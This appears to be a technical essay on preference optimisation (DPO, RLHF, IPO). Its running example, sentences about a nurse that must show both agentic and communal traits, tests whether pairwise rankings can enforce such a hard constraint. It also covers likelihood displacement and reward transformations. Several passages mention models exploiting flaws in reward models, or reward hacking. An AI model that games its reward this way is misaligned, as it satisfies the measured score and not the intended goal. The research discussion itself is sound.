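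Their results also imply that when a program checks a hard constraint, its comparisons determine neither a zero nor a scale for the scores. When raters sometimes disagree, the rate of disagreement shows how far apart two scores are. Comparisons without noise show only the order, which stays the same if all the returns are multiplied by a positive number. The program's comparisons are noiseless in this sense because a passing answer always beats a failing one.

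*DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an answer's "baseline desirability" from how good it is relative to the other answer in its pair. It uses GPT-4's scores, from 1 to 10, for answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and counts an answer as accepted if it scores 7 or more and rejected if it scores below 4. DPO treats a pair scored 9 and 8 the same as a pair scored 3 and 2, although the first contains two good answers and the second two bad ones.

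For the nurse task, a rater might reasonably prefer a sentence with one trait to a sentence with none. DPO would then train the model to favour the partial success, initially giving this pair the same weight as one whose chosen answer meets every requirement. The ranking may be right, but the loss does not reflect that both answers failed.

### Improving on the reference model while preferring the wrong answer

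The margin measures change since the start of training, so it does not guarantee that the model is more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. The reference model in the example writes "A only" nine times as often as "both". Suppose training raises the probability of "both" from 1% to 2% and lowers that of "A only" from 9% to 4%. The margin is now 1.5 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.62, but the model still writes the rejected response twice as often as the chosen one.

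For a given pair, a model can favour the chosen answer more than the reference model did but still give the rejected answer a higher probability. Yang and colleagues call the set of such models the "undesirable solution space". They describe DPO as optimising relative advantage over the reference model rather than absolute agreement with human preferences.

However, a model outside this region can still rarely comply. Model 2 is outside it because it writes "both" more than twice as often as "A only", yet it complies only 0.5% of the time. Ranking the two responses in a pair correctly is therefore a weaker property than complying often.

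Yang and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from the same observation. They argue that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the best RLHF model favours the chosen answer in every pair. The best RLHF model satisfies

log( opt(chosen) / opt(rejected) ) = log( ref(chosen) / ref(rejected) ) + Δr/β

where Δr is the difference in reward. In the nurse example the first term on the right is ln(1/9), or about −2.2. At β = 0.1, the best RLHF model therefore favours the balanced sentence only if Δr exceeds 0.22, which under Bradley-Terry means that more than about 55.5% of raters prefer it.

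### Does the equivalence with RLHF depend on the reference model?

DPO's derivation needs only the identity linking reward to policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this identity holds whichever answer the best model favours, so the derivation does not need the theorem's stated condition.

A case where their condition fails shows that RLHF and DPO can still agree. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the balanced sentence. The best RLHF model then writes "A only" about 1.2 times as often as "both". If we train a model with DPO on a very large number of votes, 55% of which mark the balanced sentence as chosen, the loss is lowest when σ(β × margin) equals 0.55, which gives exactly the same ratio.

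The proof that RLHF and DPO diverge takes the best RLHF model, shifts some probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and shows that the DPO loss falls. The calculation never uses the condition that fails, so it would also hold for a pair that meets that condition. It does require that the pair appear in the data with only one label. A wider margin then always lowers the loss, so the minimum lies at an infinite margin regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns to the two answers.

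Hu and colleagues had already identified this problem. If each prompt has one pair with one label, as in some public datasets, the ideal DPO solution does not depend on the reference model for any positive beta. This is because a single label cannot record disagreement among raters, so the data implies certainty even where people are divided. When the label comes from a rule that a program checks, the certainty is real and the reward gap is infinite, so the condition of Yang and colleagues holds for every pair to which the reference model gives positive probability.

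Practical limits on training also cause DPO and RLHF to produce different models. The derivation linking them assumes that the model can take any form, but developers stop training early and penalise large weights. In their three-response test, Hu and colleagues added the same penalty to both methods. The two models were almost identical without the penalty and diverged as it grew. They argue that DPO's original link to RLHF therefore cannot fully explain its success in practice.

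### What a weak reference model changes

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. That share depends heavily on the scale of the rewards, and stronger preferences would lower it. The average Δr/β in their data was 0.20, so the average reward gap was only 0.02, at which raters would choose the preferred answer 50.5% of the time. Because the gaps are so small, the share of violations is close to the share of pairs in which the reference model assigns the rejected answer a higher probability. In three other models that they deliberately made worse, the two shares differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

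They also argue that DPO can become trapped, because its gradient is weak when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. But every pair starts with a margin of zero, and so with the same weight of one half in the gradient. The weight falls only as the margin grows. In the nurse example, the model has caught up when the margin reaches 2.2, and the weight has then fallen only from 0.50 to about 0.45.

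The concern is more serious for long answers, because log-probabilities add up over many words. The log-probability gaps in their data had a standard deviation of 46.7. If the chosen answer starts 46.7 behind the rejected one, the pair's weight is below 0.01 once the two are equally probable, and nearly 99% of the possible reduction in loss has already happened. So a low DPO loss is not evidence that a model favours the chosen answers. This part of the result is useful and remains true even though the claimed condition for equivalence does not hold.

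To test the effect of a poor reference model, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of a dataset, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline model's. After correction for length, the DPO models won 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% of comparisons, respectively. Models trained from the same starting points with a modified loss that requires a larger margin won between 24% and 28%.

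The results support the claim that DPO can struggle to recover from a bad starting model, but performance did not decline steadily as the damage increased. DPO did slightly better at 40% than at 30%, and the larger fractions also left fewer pairs for preference training. The usual SFT stage improves the model before DPO instead of damaging it, so DPO has less to correct.

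## Can a ranking express an AND at all?

Any conjunction can be expressed as a ranking, although Mahesh contrasts the two. For a rule that requires two traits, the ranking puts every sentence with both traits on an upper tier and every other sentence on a lower one. In pairwise comparisons, each upper-tier sentence beats each lower-tier one, and sentences on the same tier tie. Anyone who had the complete list of comparisons could recover the rule, because only sentences with both traits ever win. The reward b(y), which is 1 for sentences with both traits and 0 for all others, gives the same ranking.

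The comparisons also distinguish AND from OR. Both rules rank "confident and caring" above "late again", but only AND ranks it above "confident and decisive". OR ranks those two equally.

AND is one of the easier logical rules for a ranking to express, because even a very simple score can do it. If a sentence earns some points for an agentic word and some for a communal word, sentences with both score highest. The same kind of score could not express "exactly one of the two traits", because it would have to add points for an agentic word when the sentence had no communal word and subtract them when it did.

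Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, make the related claim that binary comparisons "cannot represent preference distributions that depend on multiple, potentially competing objectives". They argue that in general no single score ranks one answer above another exactly when it is better on every criterion. The nurse example supports this. A balanced sentence is better than a "neither" sentence on both traits, so it must score higher. But "both" and "A only" are equal on trait A, so they must have the same score. "A only" and "neither" are equal on trait B, so they must also have the same score. The score for "both" would then have to equal the score for "neither" and also exceed it.

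A conjunction only requires a score that puts answers meeting every requirement above answers that fail any of them. The order among the failing answers doesn't matter. Sun and colleagues want one model that lets developers change the balance between goals such as helpfulness and honesty after training. A single ranking loses information needed for that, but a conjunction fixes the balance in advance.

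### How large a reward does the rule need?

In the RLHF objective, the KL penalty works against the reward, so the best model's compliance depends on the size of the reward relative to beta. Suppose that a compliant answer earns Δ more than a failing one. The best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Its compliant answers therefore have a total probability of c × exp(Δ/β) / Z, where c is the reference model's compliance, and its failing answers have (1 − c) / Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

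odds of compliance after training = odds before × exp(Δ/β)

The odds of compliance are the compliance rate divided by the non-compliance rate. Raising compliance from 1% to 99% moves the odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so the reward gap must be 9.19β, or about 0.92 at β = 0.1. Half of that gap would raise compliance only to 50%.

Compliance of 99.9% needs a gap of 11.5 units of beta, and each additional nine adds about 2.3 units, so 99.99% needs 13.8. Perfect compliance would require infinite odds, which no finite gap produces. As the gap grows, the best model approaches the filtered distribution, because the probabilities of all compliant answers grow by the same factor and stay in the same proportions.

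The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it also fails if the reference model never complies. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's implicit reward is undefined for answers the reference model gives zero probability, and poorly calibrated for those it gives a small probability.

### Adding up traits or rewarding only the whole

An additive reward is the sum of a separate reward for each trait. If every requirement counts equally, it is a pass-rate reward, which is proportional to the fraction of requirements met. An all-pass reward is nonzero only when an output meets all of them. The table shows the best model under each reward. Both rewards have a maximum of 6 units of beta, and the additive reward gives 3 units per trait.

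| The sentence contains | Reference model | Additive reward | All-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1% | 46.6% | 80.3% |
| A only | 9% | 20.9% | 1.8% |
| B only | 10% | 23.2% | 2.0% |
| Neither | 80% | 9.2% | 15.9% |

Both rewards are highest for balanced sentences, and compliance approaches 100% as either reward grows. At any finite strength, they produce different models. The additive reward multiplies the probability of sentences with exactly one trait, relative to those with neither, by about 20, and 44.1% of outputs end up with exactly one. The all-pass reward adds nothing for a single trait, so more of its failures have neither. Reaching 99% compliance would take an additive reward of 7.5 units per trait, or 15.1 in total, compared with 9.19 for the all-pass reward.

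The smallest reward gap between a compliant answer and a failing one limits compliance. For any reward, the odds of compliance grow by a factor of at least exp(smallest gap/β). Under the additive reward above, a near miss scores only 3 units below a compliant answer.

Trained reward models cause a worse problem, because their scores are graded. A score for agentic tone might keep rising as a sentence adds words like "confident", "decisive" and "ambitious". If that sentence scores 8 for agentic tone and −1 for communal tone, its total of 7 beats the 6 of a balanced sentence that scores 3 for each. The plain sum is then no longer highest for sentences that meet both requirements, and a stronger reward moves the model further away from them.

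### Making a sum behave like an AND

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, found a way to add scores that avoids this. They start from reward models fitted to preference pairs, whose scores have no pass mark, and supply one. For each prompt and property they pick a reference value, in principle the score of a reference answer. Another answer is "good" if a rater would prefer it to that reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

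P(good) = σ( r(y) − r(reference answer) )

Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change this difference. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". No stock reply is helpful, so the reference score for helpfulness was the 85th percentile for each prompt, estimated from 64 answers sampled from the SFT model.

The aim is to sample from the starting model's distribution given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is proportional to ref(y) × P(good). The best model under the RLHF objective is proportional to ref(y) × exp(reward/β). With β = 1 the two are the same if the reward is

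log P(good) = log σ( r(y) − r(reference answer) )

The log-sigmoid reward rises almost one for one with the original score when that score is well below the reference value, but soon flattens above it. Suppose raters prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the original scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid rewards multiplies it by only 1.01. Other values of β strengthen or weaken this preference for the second answer.

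To combine properties, Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgement on each property is independent of the others. The probability that an answer is good on all of them is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log P(good on A and B) = log P(good on A) + log P(good on B)

They point out that without an assumption like this, the separate scores cannot determine the conjunction. When a program checks each rule, the assumption holds automatically, because the text alone determines every verdict.

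Their example compares an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, A and B, with one that does so 45% of the time on A and 99% on B. The two answers' raw scores add up to the same total, so a plain sum ranks them equally. The transformed sum multiplies the balanced answer's probability relative to the other's by about 1.8.

This is a soft AND, and for yes/no traits the transformed sum is still additive. If a present trait scores 3 above the reference value and a missing one scores 3 below, the difference between log σ(3) and log σ(−3) is exactly 3. Each missing trait therefore lowers the sum by 3, and with β = 1 this gives the table's additive column, with 46.6% compliance. That result is correct for an uncertain judge. Since σ(3) is about 95%, this judge would wrongly pass a missing trait about 5% of the time, and balanced sentences are so rare under the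 reference model that more than half of the sentences passed on both counts would lack a trait. As the judge becomes more certain, a missing trait lowers the reward more. In the limit the reward is log b(y), which is zero for a pass and minus infinity for a failure.

### Experiments with transformed rewards

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness on Anthropic's public preference data. They combined the scores either with the transformed sum or with a weighted sum of the raw scores, and for the weighted sum they reported the best of nine weightings. They judged the results with a larger reward model that was not used in training. An answer counted as a win only if it beat the SFT model's median answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

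Wang and colleagues first used best-of-k sampling, which draws k answers from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest combined reward. This doesn't train the language model further, so it tests the reward separately from the optimiser. With k up to 191, the transformed sum won more often than the raw sum. It also did better in RLHF, at all distances from the SFT model. They attribute the advantage at small distances mainly to the AND effect, because a model that has barely moved has had little chance to exploit flaws in the reward models. At large distances, the raw sum's results got worse as this exploitation set in, and the gap widened. Answers chosen with the transformed sum tended to have two similar scores, while those chosen with the raw sum more often had one high score and one low one.

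The judge was trained on the same preference data as the rewards, so it may share their errors. The SFT median is also a modest pass mark. But an ablation on helpfulness alone supports the theory. Subtracting the reference value without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because a shift that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which model is best. Using the log-sigmoid with one fixed pass mark for all prompts made the results worse.

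DPO has no explicit reward to transform, but Wang and colleagues observe that developers who want several properties still need some combined score to rank the answers in each pair. A transformed sum can be that score. In the example with 90% on both properties, the balanced answer would have the higher transformed sum and be marked as chosen, while the raw sums would be tied.

Later work supports treating low scores differently from high ones, but not this exact formula. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) penalised harmlessness scores below a threshold twice as steeply and applied a logarithm above it, then added the unmodified helpfulness score. Excluding ties, their model beat one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons.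 Each test used its own prompts, so the results don't show how often a single answer was both helpful and harmless.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the log-sigmoid transform on a single reward with Gemma2-2B, a small open model. After one pass through the data, the trained model won 47.6% of comparisons with the SFT model it had started from, after correction for length, so it was slightly worse than before training. The transform still helped a great deal, since a model trained on the raw reward won only 0.1%. A model trained with their own method, which uses the sigmoid without the logarithm, won 70.8%. The experiment did not test the AND effect, since it had only one reward.

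Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded, partly because very large ones destabilise training. A hard constraint would need an unlimited gap in reward between passing and failing. A bounded reward can still come close, since a reward of 1 at β = 0.1 gave the earlier figure of 99.6%.

### When would DPO reach full compliance?

The odds formula has a counterpart for DPO that does not involve a reward. The margin compares how much the probabilities of two answers have changed relative to the reference model. Suppose that every pair of a compliant and a failing answer has a margin of at least m. Then each compliant answer's probability has changed by a factor at least e^m times as large as each failing answer's, so the odds of compliance have risen by at least a factor of e^m. A complete set of comparisons therefore guarantees a minimum level of compliance, although no single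 comparison does.

In the example, a margin of 9.19 on every such pair is enough for 99% compliance. At β = 0.1, the loss on a pair with that margin is 0.34, about half its starting value. A similar loss, 0.36, was compatible with only 0.5% compliance in the earlier example, because the training pairs there compared balanced sentences only with "A only" sentences.

#### Consistent labels

If every label ranks one answer above another, the implied reward gap between them is infinite, so the losing answer gets zero probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) treats this as overfitting. But zero is the right probability for an answer that fails a rule checked by a program.

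IPO was designed to avoid this behaviour, but its finite target margin limits compliance with a hard constraint, whereas the ideal DPO solution has no such limit. At β = 0.1, the target margin is 5. If IPO reached it for every pair of a compliant and a failing answer, the odds of compliance in the nurse example would rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and compliance would stop at 60%.

The same property can reduce variety. In a three-answer test with one consistent label per pair, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO moved all the probability to the top answer at every setting of beta they tried. So if the labels also rank compliant answers against one another, the ideal solution may be to always give one favourite balanced sentence. Labelling those pairs at random, half each way, would keep the compliant answers in the same proportions as in the reference model.

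Occasional random errors do much less damage than systematic ones. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, Chen and colleagues' formula would still give a multiplier of 19¹⁰ at β = 0.1, which is effectively full compliance. But if raters regularly prefer an elegant sentence with one trait to a clumsy one with both, they teach the model a different ranking.

#### Coverage of every kind of failure

Pairs do not determine how often a model produces the kinds of answer they leave out, which is why Models 1, 2 and 3 could have the same DPO loss. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *The Importance of Online Data* using a condition called global coverage, which limits how many times more probable any answer can be under any possible model than under the distribution that supplied the pairs. They prove that when this condition holds, DPO's distance from the best achievable objective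 is at most proportional to this limit times its typical error in estimating rewards on the data. Without it, a model can estimate those rewards almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad.

Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference model only ever produces two of them. If the trained model underestimates the reward of both by 0.01, then at β = 0.1 each has about 90.5% of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which appears nowhere in the data. This happens even though the error looks negligible on every pair.

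Song and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs less coverage because it penalises distance from the reference model on new outputs from the model being trained. To test this in practice, they added such a penalty to DPO, using new outputs but no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. This fits their account, though the penalty could also have helped in other ways.

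The theorem describes the worst case. Global coverage, taken literally, is impossible for language because most possible sentences are extremely rare. But networks generalise, and Song and colleagues also construct a case in which answers share features and DPO can raise the probability of the best answer even though it never appears in the data. In the nurse example, the pairs can leave out some unbalanced sentences as long as they represent each way of failing well enough for the model to extend the pattern. The theory gives no estimate of how many pairs that takes.

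#### Enough optimisation

Every real training run stops at a finite margin. At β = 0.1, the loss is still widening the margin quickly when the nurse model reaches 99%, since the weight on each pair in the gradient has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.29. At β = 1, that weight would be about 0.0001, and progress would have nearly stopped. Early stopping and penalties on large weights also keep the margins small.

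### Which version of the claim survives

Preferences can logically encode a conjunction. A two-tier ranking, with responses that meet every requirement above all others, expresses an AND exactly, and a yes/no reward represents that ranking. If the comparisons are complete and consistent, the DPO loss approaches its minimum only as compliance approaches 100%.

A limited set of pairs, however, does not uniquely specify the AND. Many models can fit the same 750 pairs equally well but comply at very different rates, and which one training reaches depends on what the pairs cover and how the network generalises. No finite reward gap gives exactly 100% compliance under DPO, but the same is true of reinforcement learning with an all-pass reward, so this weakness is not specific to rankings.

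Mahesh's result is compatible with this weaker claim. If his model started at 0.1% compliance, a uniform margin of 3.9 would raise compliance to 4.5%. Reaching 99% from the same start would take a margin of 11.5.

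## What happens to compliant answers during DPO training?

During DPO training, compliant answers often become less probable even when every pair marks them as chosen. The loss still improves because the rejected answers lose probability faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which they define as a drop in both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers during training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, measured relative to the reference model. The margin alone doesn't explain why the chosen answers become less probable, since each update also pushes their probability up.

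### How an upward push can end in a fall

Suppose a model stores a separate score for every answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. In this model, a DPO update on one pair raises the chosen answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount and leaves the others alone, so the chosen answer always becomes more likely. In the nurse example, if "both traits" is chosen over "A only" and each score moves by 1, the probability of "both traits" rises from 1% to 2.8% and that of "A only" falls from 9% to 3.4%.

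A real language model has no separate scores. It computes every probability from the same weights, so a change aimed at one answer moves others too. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, and let g_r be the same for the rejected answer. A small DPO step moves the weights along g_c − g_r. Apart from a shared positive factor, the log-probabilities then change as follows:

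chosen: |g_c|² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − |g_r|²

margin: |g_c − g_r|²

Here g_c and g_r are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A small DPO step can't shrink the margin between these log-probabilities, but it lowers the chosen answer's log-probability whenever g_c · g_r is larger than |g_c|². For example, if |g_c|² is 1, g_c · g_r is 1.5 and |g_r|² is 4, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the rejected answer's by −2.5. The margin grows by 2 even though both answers become less likely. A small SFT step on the chosen answer always raises its log-probability, because the change has only the |g_c|² term.

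The chosen answer's probability falls only if its gradient and the rejected answer's gradient point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. Long answers tend to have large gradients because every token adds a term, and improbable tokens add larger terms.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated g_c · g_r on UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama 3-8B after SFT. It was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, so in most of them, the part of the update that lowers the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's. The chosen answer's probability may still rise in those pairs if the part of the update that raises it is stronger.

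### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues tested the simplest case. Their prompts ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and the model answers with a single token. After a short SFT stage on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability, before and at its lowest | Similar tokens that gained | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
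|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96%, 27% | variants of "yes" | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85%, 1% | a variant of "no" | "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99%, 77% | variants of "yes" | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65%, 44% | variants of "no" | "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99%, 3% | variants of "yes" | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98%, 39% | variants of "sure" | "maybe", "no", "never" |

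The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space, but a model treats them as separate tokens. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Llama-3-8B's fall from 99% to 3% is benign because the model still outputs a form of "yes". OLMo-1B's fall from 85% to 1% is catastrophic because training it to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The results were similar without the SFT stage and with IPO instead of DPO.

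The cause is how the model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and each possible next token as another list. A token's score is the dot product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never", and scores rise most for the tokens whose lists align best with that difference.

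A made-up example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can raise the score of "Yes". Each word has two numbers, the first for how negative it is and the second for how emphatic: No = (2, 0), Never = (3, 2) and Yes = (−2, 0). Subtracting Never from No gives (−1, −2), and moving the hidden state by that amount changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −7 and "Yes" by +2. The model has learned to prefer "No" to "Never" by moving away from negative words in general.

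### Why near-identical pairs are a hard case

Choosing between "The nurse was confident and caring" and "The nurse was confident and bold" is also a one-word choice. Since the shared words cancel, the update moves the hidden state after "confident and" in the direction of "caring" minus "bold". This subtraction largely removes what the two words share, such as being praise for a person. The words that become more likely might include "supportive", which is on Mahesh's communal list, but they might also include "kind", which isn't, or words that don't describe a trait.

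However, overlap in wording does not reliably predict displacement. Other researchers had proposed using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, to predict it. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. In almost every group, the chosen answers became more probable, even when the two answers in each pair were very similar.

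A pair of identical answers is also harmless, because the two answers' gradients cancel and the pair has no effect on training. Yang, Jiang and colleagues use such a pair to illustrate the problem of similar pairs. It comes from UltraFeedback, and both answers are "Female."

Razin and colleagues found a better predictor, which they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_c be the sum of the model's hidden states as it reads the chosen answer, taken just before each token, and S_r the same for the rejected answer. Then

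CHES = S_c · S_r − |S_c|²

This has the same form as the condition for a fall in the chosen answer's probability, with hidden states in place of gradients. In each model plotted, ranking groups of pairs by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. High-scoring pairs made the chosen answers much less probable, while low-scoring pairs made them more probable, so DPO doesn't always lower the probability of chosen answers.

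The score depends partly on length. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states of different answers were positive, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score. If two answers differ only in their last token, S_c equals S_r and the score is zero. The nurse pair above is such a case, and its outcome depends on the lists for individual words, as in the one-word experiments.

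### An experiment in which refusals fell

The same mechanism can reduce compliance with a yes/no rule. Razin and colleagues tried to train the instruction-tuned models Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. DPO training lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

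For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to make one refusal less likely relative to another. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals. But when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rate fall again.

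This is the clearest evidence that displacement can damage compliance. Off-policy data cannot be the whole cause, because the models themselves wrote the answers. But most of the pairs did not contrast a pass with a failure. The nurse pairs all do, so in that respect they are more like the pairs that survived the filter. They may be less like them in wording, since a refusal and a harmful answer differ in nearly every sentence, while two descriptions of a nurse may differ by one word.

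### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) report in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that lowering the probability of an improbable answer mainly raises the probability of whatever the model was already most likely to produce. They call this the squeezing effect.

It follows from the softmax. When training pushes one answer down, the score of every other answer rises in proportion to its current probability. Suppose an update only pushes down "A only" in the nurse example, with no upward push on the chosen answer:

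| The sentence contains | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1% | +0.01 | 0.5% |
| A only | 9% | −0.91 | 1.9% |
| B only | 10% | +0.10 | 5.7% |
| Neither | 80% | +0.80 | 91.9% |

"Neither" gains so much that balanced sentences lose half their probability, although training did not lower it directly. Ren and Sutherland show that the effect is stronger when the model's probabilities are already concentrated on a few outputs, and when the rejected answer was already improbable. Rejected answers in off-policy pairs are often improbable because the model did not write them.

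Ren and Sutherland's proof covers a single token with only a downward push. DPO also pushes the chosen answer up by an equal amount. If both pushes act at the same point in the text, the increases proportional to probability cancel, which gives the earlier result, with "both" at 2.8%. Squeezing can still occur after the two answers diverge, because each push then acts on a different context. They acknowledge that the full case is more complicated and rely on experiments for it.

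One study trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these fell during DPO. However, the summed log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so the model gave much more probability to the tokens it already ranked first. This may explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

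Ren and Sutherland also tested the explanation by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model trained only on chosen answers. After four passes of DPO on each model, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Other answers also lost probability more slowly, as the explanation predicts.

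*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing in models that handle images and text to "easy" rejected answers, which the model already separates well from the chosen ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so lowering the probability of bad answers needs care outside DPO too.

### When is the fall harmless?

Measurements from 2025 confirm that displacement is common. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers on test data, so the fall extends to answers the model did not train on. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. Both log-probabilities fell, and so did the combined probability of the two answers in each pair. They infer that probability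 moved to answers outside the data. This must be true, but those answers could include good paraphrases of the chosen ones.

The log-probability of a single answer is also a poor guide to what a model usually writes. An answer with a log-probability of −130, typical of those Ren and Sutherland tracked, has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁶, so the model will almost never write it word for word, before or after training. A drop in that probability matters for compliance only if the total probability of compliant answers drops too.

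In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), people wrote both the chosen and the rejected answer in each pair. DPO widened the margin between the two but made human-written answers less probable, whether or not the model had first gone through SFT on human answers. The paper also used numerical representations of the text to measure how close the models' own outputs were in meaning to human answers. DPO moved the outputs away from human answers in all four settings when it followed SFT, but closer in three of four without SFT. So when log-probability falls, the outputs may have become better or worse by this measure, depending on where the model started.

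One reason may be that a few tokens account for much of the fall. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities before and after DPO in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the one that fell furthest in each answer typically fell by about 10, which divides the token's probability by about 22,000. They argue that this is why DPO can improve a model's writing while the chosen answers become less probable. For a hard constraint, it matters which tokens fall, because a drop in the probability of "caring" would do harm that the same drop for "on every shift" would not.

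DPO improves many models despite displacement. In Cho and colleagues' main experiment, the small Qwen model followed every checkable instruction in 16.5% of prompts after SFT and in 18.7% after DPO. Razin and colleagues conclude from DPO's record on general instruction following that displacement may often be harmless in that setting.

Some reports of displacement are weaker than they look. *ACPO* (2026) describes a DPO run on a vision-language model in which the implicit reward of the chosen answers rose, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. As usually defined, this reward starts at zero. A final value of +2 means that the chosen answers ended up more probable than they began, so no displacement occurred by Razin and colleagues' definition.

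Researchers still disagree about how to treat the pairs involved in displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue and argues that pairs the model finds too similar are unsuitable for DPO's loss but still carry useful information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against simply discarding difficult pairs. Several groups have designed new losses to prevent displacement.

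### How often do trained models rank pairs correctly?

Before the work on displacement, Chen and colleagues tested whether preference training even makes models give chosen answers a higher probability than rejected ones. In 2024 they measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model does this, for widely used models including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. Accuracies were below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, four models scored 40% to 42%. Chosen answers are often longer, which lowers their total probability, but adjusting for length raised these scores only to 53% or 54%. A model that perfectly optimised its training objective would usually have scored above 90%.

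Chen and colleagues also followed a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters through DPO training. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the margin grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly. The researchers prove that if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is higher than for the preferred answer by c, DPO corrects the ranking only once the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). The hardest pairs to correct in their data were much longer than the easy ones.

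These figures describe an earlier generation of models, and ranking accuracy does not measure output quality. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The later measurements of displacement help explain this, because a model can rank the two answers in a pair correctly while giving more probability to worse answers outside the pair.

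### Could displacement explain the trait-free outputs?

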